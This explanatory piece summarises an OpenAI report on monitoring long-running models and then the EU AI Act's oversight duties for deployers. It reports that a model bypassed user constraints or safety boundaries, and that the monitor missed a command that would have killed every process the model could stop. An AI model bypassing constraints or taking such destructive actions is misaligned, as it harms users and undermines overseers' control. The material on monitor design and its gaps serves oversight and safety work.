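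OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused access to a model that works for very long periods after limited internal use revealed unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and lets it continue if the alarm was false.

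OpenAI changed the model as well. It found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions improved their behaviour. It also turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything it missed was low-severity, but gives no figures. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out before running. The low-severity rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the command would have done.

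The first version of the monitor was deliberately designed to interrupt people more than necessary, and OpenAI has been tuning it since. A pause halfway through a change can do harm, so the operator should decide in advance at which points the monitor may stop the agent.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this monitoring will become a legal duty. Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. They must assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to its provider's instructions, and retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents.

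The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only cleans up a staging server would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so its operator could choose whether to adopt these practices.
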